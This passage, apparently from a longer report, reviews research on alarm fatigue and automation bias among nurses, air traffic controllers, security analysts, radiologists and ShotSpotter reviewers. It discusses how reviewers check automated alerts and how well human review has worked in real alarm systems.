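In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after the heaviest alarm exposure. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but a patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also keep the nurse busy in other ways. The sample was too small to adjust for workload, and the intensive care group with the heaviest exposure contained only 27 alarms.

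Bonafide's team studied response times again using 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses, enough data to adjust for other factors. Responses were still slow, averaging more than ten minutes, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site. But this time, the number of useless alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how long a nurse took to respond. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists the time the nurse had been working, the severity of the patient's condition and the number of patients per nurse as predictors.

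The researchers suggested that months or years of useless alarms may matter more than the last two hours. That could be true, but a study in which every nurse has had years of exposure to them can't test it. The second study does support ordinary tiredness, overload and sensible guesses about which patients are likely to be in trouble as explanations.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, using 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour, which would roughly double the load in the two busier departments, was associated with an added delay of one second for high-severity alarms and about 27 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff seem to have prioritized the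 urgent alarms and let the others wait, although a quick confirmation doesn't prove that anyone judged the alarm correctly.

Prescribing software provides a further test because it records whether the doctor accepts or overrides each warning. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 warnings and found that doctors overrode 53 percent of them. They judged about half of the overrides in a sample appropriate, ranging from 92 percent for allergy warnings to 12 percent for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are correctly rejecting bad warnings, ignoring good ones, or both.

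Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians became less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they saw in the same consultation, and when more of the reminders were repeats. But they didn't grow steadily less responsive to a newly introduced alert over the following months, as they should have if they were gradually losing trust.

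### Air traffic controllers

The best-known evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Controllers' computers project the paths of aircraft and raise a conflict alert when two are likely to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 495 of these alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports. Overall, 45 percent were false, and the rate varied from 28 to 58 percent.

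Wickens and colleagues did not find that controllers at the centres with the most false alerts ignored real alerts more often or reacted to them later, as would be expected if false alerts wore down trust. Those centres had more alerts that nobody acted on, but there was no sign that these were real alerts. Often the controller had changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a companion paper on nearly the same data, also found that aircraft were no more likely to come too close to each other at centres with more false alerts.

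This evidence is strong in one respect, because the controllers were professionals doing their normal work with real aircraft, whereas Bliss's volunteers had little to lose. It also shows that a count of ignored alerts is a poor measure of alarm fatigue, since a controller who ignores a false alert, or one about a conflict already dealt with, is doing the job properly.

The controllers were also already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could usually judge an alert from what they knew, which explains much of the result. When a conflict was hard to picture from the radar display, they complied with alerts less and relied more on the absence of an alert. Trust in the alarm mattered most when they could not easily check it. The nurses in the first children's hospital study, by contrast, received a text message with only a room number and the word "monitor", and they had to walk to the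 room to learn anything else.

The result may not extend to alerts that are nearly always false. When roughly half of the alerts are real, a controller regularly sees correct ones. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts between airports were a nuisance, along with 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They judged alerts partly by whether controllers responded, so they might have counted a real alert that a controller ignored as a nuisance. In West African airspace, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). None of the centres that Wickens and colleagues studied had a false alert rate close to that.

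### People whose only job is to check alerts

Most of this evidence concerns people who are doing other work when an alarm goes off. A nurse who ignores an alarm saves a walk and can finish giving a drug to another patient. A full-time reviewer saves only a few seconds by cancelling an alarm without looking, so they should be less tempted to skip the check.

Many hospital patients outside intensive care wear a wireless heart monitor that sends its signal to a bank of screens. In some smaller hospitals, intensive-care nurses watch those screens while looking after their own patients, according to AHRQ PSNet. Other hospitals employ monitor watchers whose only job is to watch the screens.

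*Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses' Exposure to Alarms* (Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied two months of alerts at a hospital in Baltimore. Two watchers, medical assistants with extra training, monitored up to 96 patients on screens. They had 15 seconds to cancel an alert that suggested a lethal rhythm, 30 seconds for a very fast or slow heartbeat, and 60 seconds for a loose wire or low battery. If they did nothing, the system texted the patient's nurse.

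The watchers cancelled 18,051 of 20,775 alerts, or 87 percent. That cut the number reaching nurses from about 340 a day to about 45. The watchers were more cautious when the stakes were higher, cancelling about 97 percent of the heart-rate alerts but 74 percent of the 6,954 that suggested a lethal rhythm. Some of that difference may reflect the 15-second limit, because alerts the watchers had no time to judge went to the nurse as if confirmed.

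None of the suspected lethal alerts led to an emergency resuscitation. This is reassuring about the 5,170 that the watchers cancelled, although the researchers did not check those recordings for shorter episodes that a doctor would have wanted to know about. It also means that the watchers apparently saw no lethal rhythm that called for resuscitation in two months. They removed many false alarms, but the study can't show whether they would have recognised a real emergency after so long without one.

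Review had relieved the nurses' overload, but they still didn't have much reason to trust the next message. About 1,780 warnings of a possible lethal rhythm reached their phones, and probably all of them were false. Police officers who answer confirmed gun alerts would be in a similar position if nearly all of those alerts were false.

Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, moved the technicians who watch its heart monitors off-site. Daniel Cantillon, the remote unit's medical director, argued in Healio (2016) that activity at a nursing station can distract on-site staff from the monitors and that other duties may divide their attention. In the remote unit, one technician watches up to 48 patients, according to Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016). The technicians phone the nurse about a problem, or call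 the emergency team directly if a patient seems close to cardiac arrest.

Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* summarises results that Cantillon and colleagues (2016) published from the unit's first 13 months, covering about 99,000 patients. Of the patients for whom staff called an emergency team, 979 had shown a change in heart rhythm or rate within the previous hour. The technicians spotted the change and accurately warned the ward in 772 of these cases (79 percent). They also called emergency teams directly for 105 patients, 27 of whom went on to have a cardiac arrest. Staff revived 25 of the 27.

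That performance is good for people watching dozens of patients each, but the technicians failed to give an accurate warning in 207 cases, about one in five. The study doesn't distinguish between possible causes, such as a disconnected wire or a distracted technician. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* attributes about 42 percent of the unit's notifications to problems such as loose wires and lost signals.

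The evidence that the unit made patients safer is weaker than the title of the clinic's article suggests. There were 122 cardiac arrests, compared with 126 in the previous 13 months, which is no real change. The clinic also tightened its rules on who needed monitoring during this period, which cut the weekly number of monitored patients by 15.5 percent. The fairest reading is that the hospitals monitored fewer people without having more arrests. An older comparison in *Does your telemetry unit need a monitor watcher?* also found no difference in deaths between nine months with a dedicated watcher and nine months without, with about 1,200 patients in each period. Deaths are too rare and have too many causes for a study of that size to rule out a useful effect. Palchaudhuri and colleagues cite related work from the same decade in which watchers did help staff detect abnormal rhythms more accurately.

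*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* suggests that dedicated staff can also miss brief events in hours of normal signal, even when nobody is interrupting them. It compared technicians with an AI model at reading heart recordings from 14,606 patients, which lasted two weeks on average. The technicians found 80 percent of critical rhythm disturbances and the model found 99 percent. The technicians searched long recordings instead of judging short alerts, so their task was closer to Wolfe's than to a gun reviewer's.

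A dedicated reviewer has less reason to ignore alarms than a busy nurse does, and the watchers in Baltimore kept cancelling them selectively. Overload depends on staffing, and hospitals have had little guidance on that. *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015), a randomised laboratory trial with 42 technicians and nurses, began because no study or guideline gave a safe number of patients per watcher. Dedicated review does least to prevent the rare-target effect. If anything, a person who checks nothing but false alarms all day is especially prone to it.

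### Security analysts and school entrances

Security operations centres have full-time reviewers and far more alerts than hospitals. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Ndichu, Ban and colleagues reviewed 119 publications. They cite measurements from one large centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts had any link to a real attack. At one minute per alert, an analyst there would spend about 21 eight-hour shifts on false alerts for every real one.

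No centre can do that, so analysts take shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who write rules that hide every alert of a certain type, skim for alerts marked severe, or rely too heavily on the software's severity score. With each shortcut, analysts dismiss alerts without looking at them. An intruder who knows which alerts a centre hides can choose a method that triggers only those, a danger that hospital wards do not face.

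The survey proposes three measures of alert fatigue: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label as attacks, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The first is a good measure of overload. The survey's evidence that accuracy falls over a shift comes mostly from what analysts and practitioners report about their own work. The authors also complain that few studies in the field have tested anything in a working centre.

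School entrance scanners put reviewers under a different kind of pressure because alerts can come so quickly. Students walk between two pillars whose sensors check for the shape and metal of a weapon, and a staff member checks the student or the bag after each alert. According to the radio station WCBM, scanners in a pilot in Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, handled about 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30 percent set off an alert, which is about 4,200 checks before the first lesson. If those checks were spread evenly over the district's current 53 scanners and 45 minutes of arrivals, the team at each scanner would have a new alert about every 34 seconds.

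Most of the alerts were for things like glasses cases, laptops and water bottles. The scanners found no guns in the previous school year and, by the time of the report, one BB gun in the current one. In an earlier trial of the scanners, which are made by Evolv, six schools ran more than 73,000 scans. The scans set off over 17,500 alerts and found ten weapons, according to the local news site Baltimore Fishbowl. That means about 0.06 percent of alerts turned up a weapon, though the district's spokesman gave the share as 1 percent.

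All three mechanisms should apply here. The staff have learned that an alert usually means a laptop, a queue is forming behind the student, and many of them will never find a weapon. But they can open the bag, which gives them better evidence than any video clip. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that districts including Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina tell students to hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through, so that staff can see more easily what set off the scanner. Schools can also reduce the number of alerts by making the scanners less sensitive, at the risk of missing weapons.

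Such checks sometimes work. In March 2026, police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old after a scanner flagged a loaded handgun in his backpack. But in Dallas in April 2024, a student walked through the metal detectors at his school's entrance with a gun and later shot a classmate in the thigh. School police blamed "human error", which could mean that someone ignored an alert, rushed a search or looked at the gun without recognising it. Baltimore's count of ten weapons includes only those that staff found, so nobody knows how many of the other 17,490 or so alerts ended with staff glancing into a bag and missing a weapon.

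## What happens to reviewers when the machine is usually right?

In the invented school district, a reviewer sees about 110 false alarms for every real gun, so the natural mistake is to distrust the software. Other people who handle alarms have the opposite experience. A security analyst may find that the software's "low severity" label is correct hundreds of times in a row. A dispatcher who receives only confirmed alerts has good reason to think someone competent has already checked them. If detectors improve, more reviewers will be in this position.

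Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine that is usually right. Evidence of an error is available, but the person's attention is elsewhere. Automation bias is a shift of judgement in which people follow a machine's wrong output or overlook what it failed to flag, sometimes even after looking at the evidence. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a single model for them, centred on attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The two problems overlap, since people who trust a verdict have less reason to examine the evidence, and if they don't examine it, they have only the verdict to go on.

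Trusting an accurate machine can be reasonable. Under the threshold rule that Meyer and Kuchar give, a reviewer should demand less evidence when most alerts are real. If 90 percent of alerts are real and both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer who used to confirm 95 percent of real alerts and cancel 95 percent of false ones should move to something like the lenient threshold in the earlier table, confirming about 99 percent of real alerts but cancelling only about 84 percent of false ones. So even a perfectly rational reviewer lets through a larger share of false alarms as the machine improves, and complacency and bias add to this effect.

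### When other work competes for attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the simulation for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

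In one experiment, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant system were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those with a changing one. Some of the constant systems always caught a low share, so predictability alone may be enough for people to stop checking a machine, even if it isn't especially good.

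When participants only had to watch the system, they caught its failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable it was. This is encouraging for reviewers who have no other task, although the half-hour sessions were much shorter than a working shift.

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), Thackray and Touchstone had tested a single monitoring task for longer, at the US Federal Aviation Administration. Forty students each spent two hours at a simulated radar screen showing 16 aircraft. Their job was to spot and deal with problems such as two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half the students had software that flagged such pairs. It caught 22 of 24, missing one early in the session and one near the end. The researchers had warned the students that it would miss a few.

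The students with the software found 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed (two for each of 20 students). The students without it found 36 of the same 40. Those with the software averaged 28 seconds on the first miss, compared with 14 for those without it. By the end of the session, the averages were 26 seconds with the software and 24 without it, mostly because the students without it had slowed down.

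All nine failures came in the last half hour, five among the students with the software and four among those without. Both groups also reported much more boredom and tiredness at the end. Two hours of watching a screen apparently did more harm than help from the software. But each student encountered only two software errors, so a moderate effect of complacency could easily have gone undetected.

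### Acting on wrong instructions

In the radar experiment, the software erred only by staying silent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, also studied what people do when a machine gives them a wrong instruction. According to Aviation Today (2000), they used 80 student volunteers, half of whom had an automated aid.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment of the same design in detail. The students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. The aid announced these events and gave the student instructions. Students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

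There were 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and the wrong instruction for another six.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is the total for students without the aid minus their other two scores.

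Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent among students without it. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, even though a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted them. Skitka calls these commission errors, and 23 percent of the students with the aid made all six possible ones.

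Skitka and her co-authors wrote in their 1999 abstract that people without the aid outperformed people with it, and Aviation Today took the result as a warning about cockpit design. But in the last row of the table, the aid led students to give about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. If students had reacted the same way at any error rate, the aid would have helped overall until it failed on about one event in five. That calculation treats all events as equally important, but a single wrong instruction could matter more than dozens of correct ones.

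The students estimated on average that the aid's instructions were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so they did not follow it out of a belief that it was nearly perfect. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Reviewers can leave checking to a machine even when they know it makes mistakes.

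Skitka's second experiment tested several possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they had to, and told others about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Students who were taught about the errors followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 in the group with ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors. The order to check, the prompt and the second person had no measurable effect. The second person also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so this was a poor test of a dedicated second reviewer. Still, the result is another reason not to assume that two people who see the same machine output will make independent mistakes.

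### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Doctors who read medical images with AI help resemble alarm reviewers more closely than students with a joystick do. They have professional training, and in the reader studies they concentrate on one case at a time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists thought came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

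A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, was closer to alarm review. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI markings and once without. Some of the AI's false alarms were what this report calls look-alikes, such as a harmless widening where one artery branches off another.

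The table shows both sets of results by experience. The mammogram figures come from *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The last two columns show how often readers rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had falsely marked it.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, AI marking hidden | Brain scans rated unremarkable, AI marking shown |
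|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both studies, wrong AI output misled inexperienced readers most. By this measure, it didn't mislead the very experienced readers of brain scans at all. Very experienced mammogram readers, however, gave the correct rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The brain-scan result is encouraging but uncertain, because each figure comes from only 30 readings.

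The mammogram study probably overstates the harm from wrong AI suggestions. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. The table therefore compares results after wrong suggestions with results after right ones, and the right suggestions may have raised the first column above what the radiologists could have achieved alone.

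Even so, some of the radiologists seem to have been a poor check on the machine. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70 percent. If the rates in the table applied to all 40, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62 percent and the very experienced ones on about 71 percent. The inexperienced readers rejected enough correct suggestions, and accepted enough wrong ones, to do worse than the machine alone. But the machine was wrong unusually often in this test, because the researchers needed enough errors to measure.

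Wrong AI output can also change where readers look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI failed to point out a cancer. Readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. They had no second task, but different parts of an image can compete for attention much as tasks do. A reviewer who looks straight at the box around a suspicious object might similarly overlook something elsewhere in the clip.

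Researchers have also begun to test advice from language models. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, wrong estimates made the trainees worse at deciding what to do next but did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their BI-RADS ratings. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had rated correctly, trainees still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. In 4.3 percent of evaluations, they gave the wrong rating but chose the right management.

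In an alarm system, an example of this would be a reviewer who recognises a phone but confirms the alert anyway, because the alert seems certain to be right and someone else can deal with it. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the possibility that fluent text from a language model may make automation bias worse, but none of the studies it reviews tested this directly.

Changing readers' general attitude to AI beforehand doesn't seem to help much. A mammography pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, tried different ways of doing this and found no significant difference in errors between the groups. Readers with more experience of such software made about as many errors as those with less. A pilot study can miss a useful effect, but the result is consistent with Skitka's experiment, where the "Verify" prompt also failed.

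### Hiding the machine's prediction

If wrong predictions mislead people, a designer could hide the predictions that are likely to be wrong and leave those cases to people. Researchers call this selective prediction and have mostly evaluated it in simulations, which assume that people without a prediction decide just as they would if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states.

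The clinicians reviewed online descriptions of real patients who had been in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), treated with steroids. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. For each patient, the clinician saw the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then decided whether to give each treatment. Several physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

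Each clinician judged nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI model gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100, and three of these patients had at least one score that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model **defers** to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones.

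The researchers decided which scores to hide by checking them against the known diagnoses, which no working system could do. They also hid a few correct scores, about 11 percent of those withheld, to make the test more realistic. These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
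| Unneeded treatments given, as a share of all cases where treatment was unneeded | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed, as a share of all cases where treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong scores. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55 percent against 62, was not.

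By the signal detection formula, the clinicians' d-prime fell from about 0.75 without AI to 0.10 with wrong scores, which is close to guessing. Withholding the scores raised it to about 0.43, recovering roughly half of the loss. These values are rough because they come from averages over many clinicians and patients, but they suggest that clinicians had become worse at telling which patients needed treatment, as well as more reluctant to treat.

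Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the scores still on the screen may have made clinicians think of those conditions more readily than the ones whose scores were hidden.

The cases without AI always came first, so if clinicians drifted towards treating less as the survey went on, that would look like an effect of the AI. But drift can't explain why withholding wrong scores didn't reduce missed treatments, because both groups saw their AI cases at the same stage. The clinicians were also answering a 20-minute survey for a $50 gift card, and they might take more care with a real patient.

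Experience may also protect people here. Withholding scores raised missed treatments by 2 percentage points over the level without AI among clinicians who had used decision-support software at work, and by 13 points among those who hadn't. The researchers did not test this difference for significance. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with software might not explain the difference.

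An alarm reviewer usually has one question to answer about each alert, which is simpler than making three treatment decisions. In that respect, a better comparison is the conservation task in an earlier study by Bondi and colleagues (2022), which Jabbour and colleagues cite. The AI in that task either showed its whole answer or withheld it, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong answers.

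But a designer can't hide an alarm system's prediction completely, because the reviewer knows that the software sends only clips it has flagged. The designer could still hide the score and the box until the reviewer has made a first judgement. The reviewer would then take longer to find the object, which matters when they have only seconds.

### Losing skill over months

All these experiments lasted hours at most, and the participants could presumably still do the work without the machine the next day. Months of working with a machine might make people worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies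 done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones, a drop of about a fifth. By the later period, the doctors were using the AI on some days and working without it on others.

The design can't show that the AI caused the fall. The earlier and later patients were different people, and no group of doctors worked without AI throughout the same period. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had less time for each examination, the detection rate would have fallen even if no doctor had lost skill. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test all of them without it.

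Even if the AI did cause the fall, the figures don't show whether doctors lost skill or changed their habits. A doctor used to watching for marks on the screen might search less thoroughly when there are none, and might recover after a week without AI. Lost skill could take much longer to rebuild, which is one argument for requiring regular practice without AI.

An alarm reviewer may never have to work without the machine, and every alert gives them practice at judging clips. The narrower risk is that, if nearly every alert is real, reviewers seldom have to recognise a false one, and employers see little return on training them to do so. Practice also teaches little if reviewers never find out which of their decisions were wrong.

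### How an alarm reviewer's job differs

People who watch hospital monitors see every patient's heart trace as well as the alerts, so they can make Skitka's omission errors by missing a problem that the machine did not flag. Gun-detection reviewers cannot make these errors because they see only flagged clips.

Reviewers whose only task is checking alerts are better protected than most of Parasuraman's or Skitka's participants, unlike a school safety officer who checks alerts on a phone between other duties. But wrong suggestions still misled the radiologists, who were also judging one case at a time.

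The difference may lie in how clear the evidence was. The simulated radar printed each aircraft's altitude beside it, so anyone could check whether the machine was right by comparing the numbers. A shadow on a mammogram can remain ambiguous even after a long look, and then the machine's output may tip the radiologist's decision. If that is right, reviewers should have little trouble rejecting an alert about a phone in plain view and be most inclined to follow the machine on look-alikes.

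That would make look-alikes even more of a problem than in the earlier calculation, where the reviewer cancelled 40 percent of them. If seeing a box and a high score cut that to 20 percent, about 79 of the 99 look-alikes would pass review instead of 59. Showing a second reviewer the clip without the box or score would at least remove one source of shared error.

Automation bias can also make a reviewer cancel a real alert. When the software only flags a clip, the bias makes the reviewer more likely to confirm it. But many systems also attach a score, and a low score on a real event can lead the reviewer to dismiss it. The security analysts who rely too heavily on severity scores run this risk, even though nearly all their alerts are false and they don't much trust the alerts themselves.

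None of the experiments used a machine that was almost always right. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms, and half of the AI cases in Jabbour's survey included a misleading score. Participants saw errors often enough that they could become wary. A reviewer whose machine makes one mistake in a thousand alerts may go for weeks without seeing a mistake.

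When alerts are nearly always real, the rare-target effect works in the opposite direction. The rare target is then a false alarm, and a dispatcher's likely mistake is to miss it and send the police.

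## How has human review performed in working alarm systems?

Unlike in an experiment, usually nobody knows which alerts in a working alarm system are real, so the evidence about reviewers comes from company statistics, audits and inquiries into single incidents. Much of it concerns ShotSpotter, a network of outdoor microphones used to detect gunfire.

### Judging gunshots by ear

SoundThinking (2024), the Californian company that makes ShotSpotter, said in a letter to New York City's comptroller that it worked with more than 170 police departments. ShotSpotter's microphones, mostly on lamp posts, pick up loud bangs. Software locates each bang by comparing the times at which it reached different microphones, and classifies it as gunfire or something else. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) explains that firecrackers, backfiring cars, nail guns and hammer blows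 can all resemble shots. Max is a critic of ShotSpotter who ran the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago. He wants courts to refuse ShotSpotter evidence until proper tests have established its error rates.

The recording then goes to a reviewer, a step the company added in 2011. Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* describes a confidential manual for these reviewers. They listen to the recording and look at the shape of the sound wave, which for gunfire should resemble "a sideways Christmas tree". They also consider whether the bangs have the rhythm of gunfire, though compelling audio can outweigh everything else. The company aims to alert the police within a minute of the sound. In New York in June 2023, it took 43 seconds on average, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit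 Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (June 2024).

The reviewer works mostly from the same recording the software has already analysed, so sounds that resemble gunshots should be a particular problem. Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics, told the Associated Press that some recordings are obviously gunshots, while others are a series of pings that listeners can convince themselves are shots.

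Gun-detection reviewers see only what the software flags, but ShotSpotter's reviewers can also overturn a verdict of "not gunfire". In a 2020 Chicago case, the software classified a noise as a firecracker with 98 percent confidence, and a reviewer relabelled it as a gunshot in less than a minute. Prosecutors used the ShotSpotter data to charge Michael Williams with murdering a man in his car. He spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The reviewer may have been right, since the dismissal didn't settle whether the noise was a gunshot.

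The manual was inconsistent about how sure reviewers had to be. One of its criteria was "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind", which suggests a strict threshold. But New York's police had asked the company not to send them alerts labelled "probable gunfire", so reviewers had to classify every doubtful sound as either gunfire or not gunfire. Experts told the Associated Press that people with so little time might tend to choose gunfire.

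In June 2022, the company stopped showing reviewers the software's confidence scores, saying that other evidence was a better guide to the right answer. The change should also reduce automation bias, because a high score can no longer sway reviewers in doubtful cases. Comparing their decisions before and after the change would show whether it did.

The company likes to hire former soldiers, police officers and musicians, and it trains them on hundreds of recordings of gunfire. Max cites job advertisements for people with a year's work experience, preferably in a call centre, and court testimony that training consists of two to six weeks of on-the-job mentoring. He contrasts this with the one to two years of training that fingerprint examiners receive. The fingerprint standard is demanding for someone who decides whether to send a patrol car, but it is fairer when prosecutors present that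 decision to a jury.

### Agreement with the machine

In 2021, the company said that its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose the software classifies 1,000 sounds and gets 100 of them wrong. Three very different reviewers could all agree with it on 900:

| Reviewer | Software errors corrected, of 100 | Correct verdicts overturned, of 900 | Errors left |
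|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Overturns one verdict in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Wrong in every disagreement | 0 | 100 | 200 |

The perfect reviewer removes every error, while the other two leave the system worse than the software alone.

An overall agreement rate can also hide frequent disagreement over the difficult sounds. The New York City Comptroller notes that reviewers dismiss most of what the sensors pick up. If the software and the reviewer agreed on 900 of 1,000 sounds, and 800 of those were sounds both dismissed, the 100 disagreements would make up half of the remaining 200. The rate also counts it as agreement when both mistake a firecracker for a gunshot.

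According to the company's statement, reviewers overturned about one in ten of the software's verdicts, so they weren't simply approving whatever it decided. Across hundreds of thousands of sounds a year, that amounts to tens of thousands of changed verdicts. Nobody outside the company can say how many of those changes were improvements.

### What the police found

New York's auditors looked at what officers found when they responded. The company calls an alert "published" once a reviewer has classified the sound as gunfire and sent it to the police. In June 2023, the police received 940 published alerts:

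| Result of the first investigation | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

In the other months the auditors sampled from 2022 and 2023, officers confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts they did not confirm.

An unconfirmed alert may still have been a real shooting, so the system's precision may be higher than 13 percent. The police confirmed a shooting if they found evidence such as shell casings, a gun, a victim, a witness or video, or if someone had also called 911. In its letter, SoundThinking gives reasons why a real shooting might leave no such evidence. A revolver doesn't eject its casings, and casings from a gun fired inside a car may stay there. Some people pick up the casings. A shot may hit nobody,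 or the victim may leave, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The company also attached recordings that it considers obvious gunfire, from incidents that police never confirmed. It chose those recordings itself, so they show that some real shootings go unconfirmed but not how often.

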